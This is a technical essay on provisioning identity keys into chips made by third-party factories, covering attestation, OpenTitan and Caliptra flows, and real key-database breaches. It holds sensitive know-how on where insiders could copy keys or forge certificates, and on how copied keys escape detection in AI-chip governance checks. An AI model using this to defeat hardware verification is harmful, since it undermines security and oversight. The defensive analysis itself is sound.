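# Provisioning Cryptographic Keys into Chips Made by Third Parties

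## What a chip's key is for and who handles the chip

A cryptographic key in a chip is a number, typically a few hundred bits long, that the chip can use to prove its identity to a remote computer. Most companies that design chips do not manufacture them. They send the layout to a foundry, which makes the silicon wafers, and an outsourced assembly and test company (OSAT) packages the dies and tests the finished chips. Provisioning, which means giving a chip its keys and certificates, usually happens on the premises of these other companies.

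A chip's signature is useful only if nobody else has the key that made it and the key belongs to the chip it is supposed to identify. Otherwise, an ordinary server with a copy of the key can produce the same signature, or a valid signature can describe the wrong machine. *ZTEE*, an essay on chip supply chains by the blockchain research company Flashbots, finds the most obvious weaknesses in current practice at these two points, because users have to assume that no company in the supply chain has a copy of the key and that the service vouching for the key issues no false certificates. Even a key that was secret when the chip left the factory can leak years later if someone with physical access to the chip has the equipment to read it out.

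Three questions apply to any provisioning method: whether the key is secret, whether it belongs to a genuine chip, and whether anyone can extract it later. A method can do well on one and badly on another.

### One exchange between a verifier and a chip

Suppose a company wants to send a confidential AI model to an accelerator in someone else's data centre. It first wants to check that the machine is a real accelerator running approved firmware. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, is the internet standards community's general description of such exchanges, and it includes a similar case. A device that passes the check receives either the model or a key to decrypt a copy it already has.

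The simplest way to run the check is with a symmetric key, which both sides hold. The company sends a random number, the chip combines it with the key to compute a short code, and the company repeats the computation and compares the results. Because running the check requires the key, the company and any customer, regulator or inspector who runs it could also impersonate the chip.

A key pair avoids this. NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management* (2025), a draft from the US standards institute, describes a private key that only its owner should control and a related public key that anyone may know. Knowing the public key does not help anyone find the private key. The owner computes a signature *s* = Sign(*sk*, *m*) over a message *m* with the private key *sk*. Anyone with the public key *pk* can then run Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*), which succeeds only if that private key produced the signature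 and the message has not changed since.

With key pairs, the exchange goes as follows.

1. The company, acting as verifier, sends the chip a fresh random number *n*, called a nonce.
2. The chip has already run its firmware through a hash function, which condenses any input to a short value *h*. Nobody can feasibly construct different firmware with the same value. The chip signs the nonce and the hash together: *s* = Sign(*sk*_chip, *n* ‖ *h*).
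3. The chip returns *h*, *s* and its endorsement certificate. The certificate contains *pk*_chip and the manufacturer's signature over it, Sign(*sk*_maker, *pk*_chip ‖ details of the chip).
4. The verifier checks the certificate with the manufacturer's public key, which it obtained beforehand. It then checks *s* with *pk*_chip, confirms that *n* is the number it sent, and looks up *h* in a list of approved firmware.

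The signed report is called an attestation. The nonce prevents anyone from recording a good report and replaying it later. Birkholz and colleagues point out that the verifier learns only that the chip signed the report after the nonce was created, and that the measurements inside may date from the last time the chip started up.

OpenTitan's *Device Attestation*, part of the documentation for an open-source security chip, allows two ways to tie a public key to a genuine chip. The chip maker's certificate authority can sign the chip's certificate, or the chip can sign its own and the verifier can look up the public key in a trustworthy registry of devices. The registry removes the need to guard a certificate authority's signing key, but anyone who can add an entry to it can make a fake chip look genuine.

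### The three keys

The exchange used two private keys. The chip holds the device identity key, which is unique to that chip, and the manufacturer holds the certificate-signing key. The chip also contains a public key, the verification key, which must be authentic but need not be secret. Before the exchange begins, the chip uses this key to check the signature on firmware it is about to run.

| Key | Where it is | If someone steals a copy | If someone replaces it |
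|---|---|---|---|
| Device identity key (secret) | In one chip | The thief can sign false reports in that chip's name from any computer | Before certification, the manufacturer may certify an attacker's key; afterwards, the chip fails its checks |
| Verification key (public) | Usually the same in every chip of a design | Nothing is lost | The chip runs firmware that the attacker has signed |
| Certificate-signing key (secret) | With the manufacturer | The thief can certify any number of chips that do not exist | New certificates fail, unless the attacker also changes the public key that verifiers hold |

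Theft of an identity key also casts doubt on signatures made before the theft. NIST treats everything signed with a disclosed key as suspect unless another record, such as a trusted timestamp, shows that the signed message existed before the theft. The damage is limited to one chip unless other chips share the key, as they do with a class key, which is the same in every chip of a design or batch.

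Replacing a key before certification is the less obvious attack, and it works even against a chip that creates its own key pair and never releases the private key. The chip must send its public key to the machine that signs certificates, and an attacker who controls that path can substitute their own public key and receive a valid certificate for it. Birkholz and colleagues therefore require an intact chain of custody for the public key, even though it isn't secret.

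How much an attacker gains by replacing the verification key depends on how the chip starts. In the layered scheme that Birkholz and colleagues describe, permanent code in the chip measures the first piece of loadable software, which measures the next, and no layer can alter its own record. Unauthorised firmware would run on such a chip, but the chip would report an unfamiliar hash, which a careful verifier would notice. If the attacker's firmware does the first measurement, it can report any hash the attacker chooses.

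An attacker gains the most from stealing the certificate-signing key, because it can be used to issue false certificates and, NIST adds, false revocation lists (lists of certificates that verifiers should no longer accept). If the stolen key is the system's root key, everyone who relies on it has to install a new public key, typically through expensive physical procedures. This is a good reason to sign chip certificates with an intermediate key, as OpenTitan does, so that the root key, which certifies the intermediate key, can be kept away from the factory.

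### OTP memory, HSMs and roots of trust

One-time programmable (OTP) memory consists of fuses or antifuses, small structures that a chip can change electrically once. OpenTitan's *OTP Controller Technical Specification* gives the two properties that matter for keys: the contents survive without power, and nobody can reverse the programming. These properties don't keep a key secret, so the chip also needs circuits that control who can read the key.

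A hardware security module (HSM) is a separate machine that stores keys and computes with them without releasing them. The definitions in NIST's glossary entry *Hardware Security Module (HSM)* include safeguards that resist intrusion and leave evidence of tampering. In a chip factory, an HSM can sign certificates without the operator seeing the signing key, though an operator who controls its inputs may still get it to sign the wrong thing.

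The root of trust is the part of the chip that holds the first keys and runs first. One definition in NIST's glossary entry *roots of trust* is "A starting point that is implicitly trusted." Nothing beneath the root of trust in the chip can measure it, so a verifier has to rely on the manufacturer's endorsement or on a physical inspection.

### From layout file to data centre

Engineers at the design house first describe a chip's logic in code, using a hardware description language. Software turns this code into a list of connected gates and then into a layout file, which Flashbots compares to a giant layered image. The foundry supplies the basic building blocks for its process, and other companies may license whole components, such as memory controllers, to the design house. Even before a physical chip exists, anyone with the complete layout file can, with enough work, find any secret constant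 that the designers put in it.

The foundry makes photomasks from the layout, one plate per layer, and uses them to build up the wafers. Its staff have physical access to every die. The dies have no power at this point, so they cannot generate or receive a key. The only digital secret they can contain is one in the layout, which the foundry also has. The dies already have the small physical variations from manufacturing that a circuit called a PUF will later turn into a chip-specific value.

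The die first receives power at wafer sort, when probes touch its contacts and a tester runs the first electrical tests. The foundry, the OSAT or a specialist test company may do this work. OpenTitan's *Device Provisioning* describes a flow in which the tester first unlocks the die's test functions with a token, then calibrates the analogue circuits, runs the tests and burns an identifier into the fuses. The tester can also store further tokens and lock the die again for transport.

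Testing a chip can expose its secrets because the tester needs to see inside the circuit. OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle* describes an unlocked test state in which the debug port and the paths for testing internal logic are all open, so the hardware blocks the storage of certain root secrets. It also describes a locked state for transport, in which the chip does almost nothing until it receives the right token. These measures keep the most important keys out of the chip while it is easiest to read, but they do not stop someone at wafer sort from recording identifiers or tokens.

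The packaging plant cuts the wafer into dies and mounts them in packages. An AI accelerator usually has stacks of memory beside the processor in the same package, and these come from another supplier. In its annual report for fiscal 2026, NVIDIA (2026) names TSMC and Samsung among the foundries that make its wafers, and SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung as its memory suppliers. Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet are among the contractors that assemble, test and package its final products. NVIDIA does not say there which company sorts its wafers, though that company is the first to exchange data with a working die.

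After packaging, the OSAT's tester powers the chip up again for final test and repeats many of the measurements. In OpenTitan's scheme, it also burns more fuses to move the chip into a production state. This closes debug access and can be undone only through a separate route for repairs. The chip gets its identity after this step. Either a machine outside the chip creates the secrets and writes them in (key injection), or the chip creates them itself. In both cases, a local server with an HSM attached issues the endorsement certificate. OpenTitan does not trust the foundry or the OSAT to keep device secrets or certificate-signing keys, even though this server is on the manufacturing floor.

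Other designs leave the timing more open. Caliptra is an open-source root of trust that designers can build into larger processors. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* describes provisioning as if it all took place at final test, but allows the company that builds Caliptra into its chip to choose another stage. Choosing a later stage means that fewer companies handle the chip once it has a key, but more handle it while it has no key to prove that it is genuine.

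The finished chips go to a board assembler, which solders them onto modules, powers them up and tests them with their firmware. Server makers and distributors may handle them next. Flashbots estimate that as many as ten parties may gain access to a chip during packaging, testing and the other steps before delivery. Finally the chip reaches a data centre, where it has power almost continuously and the operator has physical access to it for years. The operator is therefore much better placed to attempt a slow physical attack than a factory worker, who may have the chip on a tester for seconds or minutes.

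A faulty chip may also go back to its maker. OpenTitan has a repair state that reopens all the debug functions, and a production chip needs its own unique token to enter it. The hardware first erases the owner's stored data. It also derives the chip's keys partly from its manufacturing state, so a chip under repair cannot reproduce the keys it used in service. A manufacturer that considers this too risky can put its chips into a variant of the production state from which they can never enter the repair state.

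### Uses in AI governance

Proposals for governing AI through its hardware rely on these keys in four main ways. The most basic is proof of identity, in which an exporter or regulator asks an accelerator to sign a nonce and so learns that a particular registered chip is still in use. The second is a location check, which also times the answer. If a signed answer reaches a server within 10 milliseconds of the question, the key used to sign it is at most about 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. The check locates the key, so it locates the chip only if no copy of the key exists elsewhere. The third is a usage licence, under which the chip runs at full speed only while it has a valid signed permission. The chip checks the permission with a verification key, so the most important requirement is that nobody can replace that key or steal the licence issuer's private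 key. The fourth is workload reporting, in which the chip would sign a record of the computations it has run, perhaps for inspectors under an international agreement. The identity key is hardest to protect in this case, because the government under inspection may control the data centre, hold the chips for years, and have a strong reason to extract a key and sign false reports.

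## Injecting keys on the factory test floor

The simplest way to give a chip a key is to let the tester write it. The design house generates a file with one key per chip and sends it to the OSAT. For each chip, the test program takes the next key from the file, sends it through the test port to the OTP memory, and reads it back to check that every fuse has the right value. It then burns a lock fuse so that nobody can read the key through the port again.

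The lock does not protect copies of the keys that already exist in the factory. The tester's operator can open the key file, record the signals between tester and chip, or find keys in the log of a failed write. Encrypting the file protects it only until it reaches the tester, which has to decrypt it. One copied file compromises the whole batch, and the chips show no sign of the theft. The chip security company Rambus says that contract manufacturers currently run the test equipment and that the keys pass through it unencrypted. Its statement is undated and it sells an alternative, so this is weak evidence of how common plaintext injection is today.

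The obvious improvement is to keep the key encrypted until it is inside the chip, so that the tester can carry it but not read it. This requires a trusted machine in the factory to encrypt the key, and a way for that machine to verify that it is encrypting the key for a real chip.

### Locked chips and unlock tokens

OpenTitan's tester burns an identifier into each die at wafer sort, well before the chip has an identity key. OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys* describes this identifier as a 256-bit number, half of which records where the hardware came from, while the other half depends on the product. The identifier isn't secret, but it is later one of the inputs used to calculate the chip's identity.

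The factory can wait to inject the secrets until final test, when the chip can leave its test states for good. Waiting also avoids provisioning dies that packaging then ruins. OpenTitan's *Manufacturing Firmware* divides the OTP memory accordingly. The factory first fills the section that controls movement between test states, then the identifier and software settings. It can fill the last sections, which hold the root key and the memory-scrambling keys, only after the chip has left its test states.

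Unlock tokens protect the wafers if they travel to another company's factory between the two tests. The hardware checks these passwords without any help from the processor. OpenTitan uses four:

| Token | What it allows | Same in every chip? |
|---|---|---|
| RAW_UNLOCK | Testing of a blank die | Yes |
| TEST_UNLOCK | Further testing after transport | The design house chooses |
| TEST_EXIT | A permanent move from testing to a development or production state | The design house chooses |
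| RMA_UNLOCK | The repair state | No |

If all the chips share one TEST_UNLOCK token, anyone who learned it on one test floor can unlock every chip in a stolen box of wafers. Giving each chip its own token means a leaked token unlocks only one chip, but the final-test site then needs a list that matches chip identifiers to tokens. OpenTitan allows a server at wafer sort to collect this list and send it, encrypted, to a cloud service.

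These tokens are less secret than the keys that come later. The tester at wafer sort handles them in cleartext, and the RAW_UNLOCK token is a constant in the circuit design, so the foundry has it too. Someone who copies the tokens could reopen a chip in transit but would find no identity key inside.

Every change of state uses up fuses, so a chip can be locked only a limited number of times. CHIPS Alliance gives Caliptra eight unlocked test states and seven separate 128-bit tokens for reopening the chip, so a token used at one test site need not work at the next.

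### Injection through a trusted appliance

In OpenTitan's final test, the tester connects to the chip through a test port and a serial link for software and data. A local network connects the tester to the provisioning appliance, which is OpenTitan's name for the server with the HSM. The appliance runs only signed software and receives its own secrets from a cloud service that first authenticates it. Apart from the chips, it is the only machine on the floor that OpenTitan trusts with secrets. The OSAT runs the tester, so its staff can see and alter anything that passes through the tester.

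The injection flow works as follows.

1. The tester reads the chip's identifier and asks the appliance for the matching tokens. The tester, and therefore the OSAT, sees both the identifier and the tokens, as does the appliance.
2. The tester sends the tokens, which move the chip out of its test states, and loads a program called the personalisation software. Permanent code in the chip checks the program's signature with a verification key before running it. The OSAT can copy this program but cannot change it.
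3. The chip generates a temporary key pair, with private key *r* and public key *R*. It sends out *R*, its identifier and a code *t* = MAC(*k*_auth, *R* ‖ identifier ‖ length). A MAC, or message authentication code, is the short code used in symmetric-key checks, and here the chip and the appliance share the key *k*_auth. The tester sees the message but not *r* or *k*_auth.
4. The tester passes the message to the appliance, which computes the code again and compares. If the codes differ, the tester stops. The tester learns only whether the check succeeded.
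5. The appliance generates the chip's secrets and its endorsement certificate, and encrypts them so that only a chip with *r* can read them. The appliance has now seen everything. The tester receives only the encrypted block.
6. The tester forwards the block in pieces of one kilobyte. The chip decrypts it, writes the secrets to OTP memory and flash, and reports whether this worked. The tester sees the report.
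7. The tester installs the firmware with which the chip will ship. The chip restarts, derives its identity key partly from a hash of this firmware, and compares the public key with the one in the certificate. The tester sees the result. The comparison fails if the OSAT has installed different firmware.
8. The appliance sends the certificate to an online registry, where the buyer can later look up the chip. The registry also distributes the list of revoked certificates. Nothing in this step is secret.

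The flow depends on *k*_auth. Without the check in step 4, the OSAT could replace *R* with its own public key, and the appliance would encrypt the chip's secrets to the OSAT. OpenTitan does not publish how the chip and the appliance arrive at this shared key, but it states that only trusted components can compute it and that the scheme assumes the foundry does not collude with the OSAT.

The published design also seems to leave a gap at step 3. The chip can send its message from a production state or from the development state, and the TEST_EXIT token lets it enter either one. The processor's debug port works in the development state, so an OSAT that chose this state could probably halt the processor during step 6 and read the decrypted secrets. The message has no field for the chip's state, so the appliance cannot detect this unless *k*_auth depends on the state or the appliance has another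 way to check.

### How the encryption works

Step 5 uses ECIES, the elliptic curve integrated encryption scheme, in which two parties agree on a key and then use it for ordinary symmetric encryption. On an elliptic curve, a private key is a number *r* and its public key is the point *R* = *rG*, where *G* is a fixed point that everyone knows and *rG* is the sum of *r* copies of *G*. Computing *R* from *r* is fast, but nobody knows a practical way to compute *r* from *R* on an ordinary computer. If another party has private key *e* and public key *E* = *eG*, both parties can compute the same point, because *eR* = *erG* = *rE*. An eavesdropper who has seen only *R* and *E* cannot compute it.

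The appliance uses two key pairs. One is its long-term pair, *a* and *A*. The other, *e* and *E*, is new for each message. It computes

*Z*₁ = *eR*
*Z*₂ = *aR*
*K* = KDF(*Z*₁ ‖ *Z*₂, part of the identifier, *R*, *A*)

where KDF is a key derivation function, which turns its inputs into a key of the right length. The appliance encrypts the secrets with *K* and adds a MAC, so that the chip can detect any change. It sends *E* and *A* along with the result. The chip computes *Z*₁ = *rE* and *Z*₂ = *rA*, and from these the same *K*.

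The long-term pair lets the chip verify who sent the secrets, because only the appliance and the chip can compute *Z*₂. The personalisation software contains a list of acceptable values of *A*, and the OSAT cannot edit the list without breaking the software's signature. If the OSAT could edit the list, it could inject a secret of its own choosing, which it would know for the life of the chip. The new pair limits the damage if someone steals *a* later. A thief who had recorded the factory's traffic could then compute *Z*₂, but not *Z*₁. The chip erases *r* when personalisation ends.

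Parts of OpenTitan's written description are still in draft. Its decryption pseudocode generates a new random key where it should use *r*, and it swaps the encryption and authentication keys, so a chip that implemented it exactly could not decrypt its secrets.

### When the appliance only signs

In the injection flow, the appliance briefly holds a copy of every secret it creates. OpenTitan's second flow avoids this. It starts with the same tokens and the same kind of signed software, but the chip then generates its secrets from its own noise source and stores them. The chip sends out only its public key and identifier, with a MAC under *k*_auth. The appliance checks the MAC, signs a certificate for the public key and returns it with another MAC. No secrets pass through the tester, so the flow doesn't need ECIES.

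| | Plaintext injection | Encrypted injection | Key made on the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who creates the secret | Design house | Appliance | Chip |
| What the tester and the OSAT see | The secret | An encrypted block | The public key and certificate |
| What the appliance sees | No appliance needed | The secret | The public key and certificate |
| What the OSAT gains if it learns *k*_auth | Not used | It can have chips' secrets encrypted to itself | It can get certificates for keys of its own |

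The last row shows why the second flow is safer, provided the chip's random numbers are good. If *k*_auth leaks, the OSAT can pass off fake chips as genuine under either flow, but under the second it does not learn any real chip's secret.

Injection remains useful when someone outside the chip needs the same secret, because the chip cannot create a shared key alone. Pay-television companies, for example, inject keys into decoder chips so that they can encrypt broadcasts for those chips. Nobody else needs a copy of a device identity key, so the main reason to inject one is that the chip lacks a good random number generator.

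OpenTitan's published firmware takes the second route. In *personalize.c*, the chip draws two random values that together form its root key, a form of side-channel masking. It checks them for obvious faults, such as a stretch of all zeros, writes both to OTP memory and locks that section. It also generates seeds for further keys, writes them to flash and reads them back. The chip does this checking itself, whereas in plaintext injection the tester does it and sees the key. The main secret that originates outside the chip is the repair token, RMA_UNLOCK, and the chip receives only a hash of it. The chip can use the hash to verify the token later, but nobody can work out the token from the hash that passed through the tester.

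OpenTitan's *ft_personalize.c* implements the next stage, in which the chip prepares three certificates. In the standard format, the appliance signs the certificate for the chip's permanent identity, and the chip signs the other two, which cover keys that depend on its firmware. Neither file computes the written design's MAC over the exported public key. The firmware lets a manufacturer add its own steps before and after signing, but a factory that added no such check and had no other safeguard would certify any public key the tester supplied.

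Caliptra's flow has a similar ending. The tester asks the chip for a certificate request with a MAC and forwards both to an HSM, which checks the MAC and signs. The HSM does not have to be in the factory. Trippel, Munjal and colleagues, in *Provisioning Flows for Caliptra Subsystem*, describe three arrangements:

- A company that builds chips for its own use can have the certificates signed during manufacturing, or store the requests in a secure database and sign them later.
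- A vendor that builds chips for one customer collects the requests and sends them to the customer, who signs them when the chips arrive.
- A vendor that sells on the open market signs the certificates itself and ships the chips complete.

When the customer signs the certificates, no signing key needs to be kept at the OSAT. The customer still has to trust the list of requests, since a false entry would give a fake chip a real certificate.

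A buyer can also add its own secrets after delivery. In OpenTitan's scheme, the chip signs a new temporary public key with its identity key, and the buyer's server checks the signature against the chip's certificates before encrypting anything with that temporary key. Because the chip can now prove its identity, this step needs neither *k*_auth nor the OSAT. OpenTitan encourages buyers to provision their secrets at this stage. The factory then has to establish only one identity per chip, which can be used to provision every later secret.

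### Two keys from two test floors

A dishonest employee could target an appliance that holds the whole secret. *Multi-stage provisioning of secret data* (2022), a patent application, proposes dividing the secret between two appliances. The first sends each die a key at wafer sort, and the second, perhaps at another site, sends another key after the wafer has been cut up. The chip then generates a key pair and signs the public key with both injected keys. The factory releases the chip only if both signatures are valid, so an insider who has copied keys at one site cannot get a fake chip approved.

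The first transfer is one-way and needs no reply from the die, which suits the short contact between probe and die at wafer sort. The application also proposes a database of the certificates that come with the two keys, and an alert whenever a certificate appears twice. This would catch a clone that goes through the same registration as the original, but not a stolen key that the thief uses elsewhere.

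The weak point is the encryption of the transfers. Both appliances encrypt with a hardware key that the application describes as a global secret, stored in the chip during fabrication or designed into its logic. Anyone with that key and recordings of the transfers at both sites can decrypt both injected keys. OpenTitan's ECIES uses a separate temporary key for each chip, so there is no common key to steal, but the chip must be able to reply.

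### Commercial services and what has shipped

A design house can buy most of this machinery. Rambus's *CryptoManager Provisioning* describes a control centre that works with an offline root authority and sends keys and permissions to tamper-resistant servers in factories. The servers connect to the existing test equipment, program the chips and return production logs. Besides keys, they can deliver settings that switch product features on or off and control access to debug ports. Rambus reports a volume of more than 2 billion devices a year but does not say how many received a secret key rather than only settings.

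Rambus' *Secure Silicon Provisioning* describes a second service, which came from Inside Secure. Its servers are on chipmakers' production lines, and Rambus acts as an independent authority that puts customers' secrets into the chips. By its own undated account, Rambus has 13 chipmaking partners and over 60 customers. The design house doesn't have to build a key infrastructure, but another company handles its secrets. Rambus presents CryptoManager's keys as known only to the chip company. To check that claim, a buyer would want to ask where the keys are generated and who can administer the servers.

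At the small end of the market, the chipmaker NXP offers a smart card that replaces the HSM. NXP's *User Guide* describes how customers can use the card to load software onto an NXP microcontroller in a factory they don't trust.

According to Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026), Chromebooks with an OpenTitan chip made by Nuvoton were on sale by March 2026, and Google expected to deploy the chip in its data centres later that year. Google does not mention which provisioning flow Nuvoton uses, so we can learn what the chip can do from the published firmware, but not what happens in the factory. OpenTitan's *Since 2018* lists an October 2025 announcement by the chip company Rivos that it had provisioned a root of trust based on Darjeeling, OpenTitan's design for use inside larger chips.

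The factory software is also public. OpenTitan (2024) released code for the appliance, a secure provisioning module and a buffer service under a licence that permits commercial use. A design house can inspect this code before agreeing to run it at an OSAT. CHIPS Alliance is still developing the equivalent reference tools for Caliptra.

### Test time and cost

Public figures for how much time provisioning adds per chip are hard to find. Rambus promises "minimal interruption" to existing manufacturing, and *Multi-stage provisioning of secret data* claims "little or no added delay". Neither gives a measurement, and both claims come from parties with something to sell or protect.

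Provisioning takes tester time because the chip has to generate keys, program fuses, and exchange messages with the appliance. With OpenTitan's firmware, it also has to reload its software after turning on flash scrambling and restart after storing its secrets. If all this takes *t* seconds on a tester that costs *c* per hour and handles *n* chips at once, the cost per chip is roughly *ct*/(3600*n*). At an assumed $100 an hour and 10 seconds, this comes to 28 cents for a chip tested alone, or 3.5 cents with eight in parallel. That would matter for a one-dollar microcontroller, but not for an AI accelerator that sells for tens of thousands of dollars.

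Larger certificates should have little effect on this. CHIPS Alliance gives the signature size on a Caliptra certificate as 96 bytes with elliptic curves and 4,627 bytes with ML-DSA-87, a scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The few extra kilobytes take little time to transfer, though the chip or an online service has to store them.

For expensive chips made in modest numbers, the fixed costs of the appliances, HSMs, secure rooms, and staff to run them at each site probably matter more. Downtime also costs money, because chips cannot get certificates while the appliance is out of action. OpenTitan requires the appliance to store its outgoing messages when the outside network fails, so that a lost internet connection does not stop the line. Mistakes can also be permanent, since nobody can reset a fuse. OpenTitan's firmware skips any section of OTP memory that it has already locked,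 so the factory can often resume provisioning an interrupted chip. If a chip loses power after writing a secret but before locking the section, the manufacturer may have to scrap it, and by final test the manufacturer has already paid to package it.

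## Who can copy or misuse a key during manufacturing

Encrypted injection and self-generated keys both stop the tester from seeing a chip's identity key. Misuse is still possible, because the companies in the supply chain also handle unlock tokens, public keys that are waiting for certificates, databases, and the chips themselves. They can do four kinds of harm:

- Someone keeps a copy of a device identity key and can sign reports in the chip's name. If the chip is an exported accelerator, a server with the copy can answer location checks from a permitted country after the accelerator has left it.
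- Someone gets an endorsement certificate for a chip that does not exist. The private key is on an ordinary server, which runs an emulator, a program that imitates the chip and can report any firmware hash.
- Someone steals a class key, or a database of many chips' keys, and so compromises many chips at once.
- A factory makes more chips than the design house ordered, gets certificates for them and sells them. These chips are genuine and their keys may be secret, but the design house does not know they exist, and neither does a government that relies on its figures.

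Comparing the number of certificates with the number of delivered chips can expose false certificates and extra certified chips, because either would leave more certificates than delivered chips. This check misses copied keys, because copying a key changes neither number.

### Why a copied key leaves no trace

Copying a key changes nothing in the chip, so an inspector can't tell from images of the chip or from its signatures whether someone recorded the key in the factory. Flashbots contrasts key copying with a hardware trojan, a malicious physical change to the circuit. An inspector with good enough equipment could find a trojan by comparing the chip with its design.

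A verifier might detect a copied key by seeing it used in two distant places at once or, if each signed report contains a counter, by receiving the same count twice. A thief can avoid both kinds of detection by using the copy only when the real chip is switched off. This is easy if the thief also owns the chip, as a smuggler or a government evading inspection would.

Factory logs may also contain evidence of copying, such as a record that someone opened a key file. But the people best placed to copy keys often control the logs as well, so a company's announcement that it has found no sign of misuse is only weak evidence that nobody made a copy.

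### What each company holds

The table assumes that the chip has ordinary defences and that the companies do not work together.

| Company | What it holds | What it could copy or forge | Would anyone notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design house | The layout, the firmware-signing key and any key file it generates | Every key in the file; firmware that leaks keys | Not the copying; a careful verifier might notice unfamiliar firmware |
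| Foundry | The layout, photomasks and unpowered dies | Any class key in the layout; extra wafers; altered circuits | Not the copying; an audit might find extra wafers, and an inspection might find altered circuits |
| Wafer-sort site | Powered dies, tokens, identifiers and test results | Tokens, and any key written at this stage; false yield figures | Not the copying; a second test might reveal false figures |
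| OSAT | Packaged chips, testers and the building that houses the signing server | Keys injected in plaintext; certificate requests for fake chips; extra finished chips | Not the copying; a count might reveal the rest |
| Provisioning contractor | Control of the HSMs, and perhaps several customers' keys | Every secret that its machines handle in readable form | Only if someone else checks the HSM logs |
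| Certificate authority | The certificate-signing key | Certificates for any public key, but no device identity keys | Only if someone compares all certificates with deliveries |
| Repair centre | Returned chips and their repair tokens | Secrets that a chip fails to erase; false reports that good chips are scrap | Token records show which chips it opened, but not what it read |

One company may fill several of these roles. Flashbots gives the example of Intel, which designs and fabricates the processors with its SGX and TDX security features and also runs the attestation service. Users then have to trust fewer companies, but fewer outsiders could compare Intel's certificates with its production.

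When a chip generates its own key, there is no key file to copy. But Flashbots warns that a company with access to an unprotected chip might still extract the key.

### Thefts of key databases

SIM cards show why a key database is an attractive target. Each card shares a symmetric key with the mobile operator, so a card maker that generates the keys also has to send the operator a copy of each one. On 19 February 2015, The Intercept used documents from the whistleblower Edward Snowden to report that American and British spy agencies had hacked Gemalto, the largest SIM manufacturer, in 2010 and 2011 (Mok, 2015, *Gemalto hacking shows that NSA and GCHQ are not shy about targeting*). According to Softpedia's *Gemalto Finds No Evidence of NSA GCHQ Stealing SIM Keys*, the British agency GCHQ described malware on several Gemalto machines in a slide and said it believed it had the company's entire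 network.

Six days after The Intercept's report, Gemalto (2015) accepted that an operation had "probably happened" but denied that it could have led to a massive theft of keys. The company had detected two sophisticated attacks in 2010, one on the office network of a French site and one that used fake emails to a customer. It found no breach of the separate networks that handled SIM keys. Gemalto said the agencies mainly tried to intercept key files in transit between card suppliers and operators. Interception failed against Pakistani operators, with whom Gemalto used a secure transfer system. The leaked documents also mentioned 300,000 keys stolen from a Somali operator, but Gemalto had never sold cards to that company.

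Android Central's *Gemalto denies 'massive theft' of SIM card encryption keys* reports that several security researchers thought Gemalto had played down the attack. Six days is a short time to rule out a theft by two intelligence agencies more than four years earlier. The total number of stolen keys remains unknown.

In its statement, Gemalto did not announce a recall. It argued that most of the cards at risk were prepaid 2G cards that people used for only three to six months, and that 3G and 4G cards were safe even if someone had their keys. The claim about 3G and 4G cards is too strong. Phones on those networks also compute their encryption keys from the card's secret and a random number that the network sends unencrypted. A thief who also had the operator's algorithm and settings could do the same calculation.

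In the SecurID case, the database belonged to the manufacturer, RSA. SecurID tokens are small devices that display a login code calculated from the time and a secret number called a seed. The customer's server uses the same seed to check the code. On 17 March 2011, RSA's parent company, EMC, disclosed that intruders had extracted information related to SecurID (EMC, 2011). Without mentioning seeds, RSA told customers that the information did not allow a successful direct attack but might weaken the tokens' protection as part of a broader one.

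Eleven weeks later RSA confirmed that attackers had used the information against the defence contractor Lockheed Martin, according to IT Pro's *RSA offers token replacement after Lockheed attacks* (2011). Executives at L-3, another contractor, mentioned cloned tokens in eWeek's *RSA Will Replace SecurID Tokens in Response to Lockheed Martin Attack*, though RSA had not confirmed that case. Cloning a token requires its seed, so the intruders probably took seeds.

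In 2009, RSA had about 40 million tokens in use at more than 25,000 organisations, according to eWeek's *RSA Warns SecurID Customers of Data Breach*. Owners could not load a new seed into a token, so the remedy was to replace it. RSA offered replacements to customers who mainly protected intellectual property and corporate networks, and extra monitoring to those with many consumers. *RSA SecurID Breach Cost $66 Million* (Schwartz, 2011) reports that the response cost EMC $66 million between April and June 2011 alone.

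Another large theft came to light in April 2025 at SK Telecom, South Korea's biggest mobile operator. The company had stored 26,144,363 SIM authentication keys without encryption, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Plenary Session Held on the 27th to Announce Investigation Results*. SK Telecom knew that its two rivals had encrypted theirs since 2011 and 2014. In its final findings in July 2025, South Korea's science ministry dated the first malware infection to August 2021, so the intruders may have had access for more than three years.

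SIM card keys leaked from SK Telecom's own servers, so better security in the card factories would have made no difference. The operator began replacing SIM cards for its 23 million users on 28 April 2025 (Kan, 2025, *Nearly 27 million mobile fingerprints leaked in South Korean telecom data breach*). Analysts estimated that the cards alone could cost $153.8 million, according to Telco Magazine's *SK Telecom Fined, Told to Boost Data Security After Breach*, and the privacy regulator fined the company a record amount of about 135 billion won, or roughly $91 million. A mobile operator has to keep copies of the keys because it uses them whenever a phone connects, but the maker of an AI accelerator doesn't need to keep copies.

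### One credential in every device

KT, a rival of SK Telecom, installs femtocells, small base stations that improve reception in homes and businesses. Government investigators found that the femtocells used identical certificates, valid for ten years (MLex, 2025), which in effect made the credential a class key.

South Korea's privacy regulator, PIPC (2026), found that attackers had copied credentials from lost femtocells into their own devices. Those devices had access to the internal network of the carrier KT from October 2024 to September 2025. The attackers made nearby phones connect to the devices, intercepted payment codes in calls and text messages, and charged about 240 million won (roughly $160,000) to 368 customers. KT looked into the odd connections only after customers complained about the payments. The regulator fined KT 54 billion won.

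KT's femtocells had identical certificates, so blocking a lost one would have blocked them all. To block the lost ones without cutting off legitimate femtocells, KT would first have had to issue new credentials to every legitimate one. A different key in each femtocell would have avoided this. The weakness began in manufacturing, where KT had no security policy for the certificates, as The Asia Business Daily's *KT Femtocell Hacking* reports from the investigators' final findings.

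### Estonian cards with keys made elsewhere

Cardholders use Estonian identity cards to log in to public services, sign contracts and vote online. Under the state's contract with Gemalto, which made the cards, each card was supposed to generate its own private keys and never release them.

In *Estonian Electronic Identity Card*, Parsovs (2020) examined the cards' public certificates and found that Gemalto had broken this rule. Several cards belonging to different people contained the same private key, so those people could impersonate each other. Two cards that each generated their own random key would practically never produce the same one.

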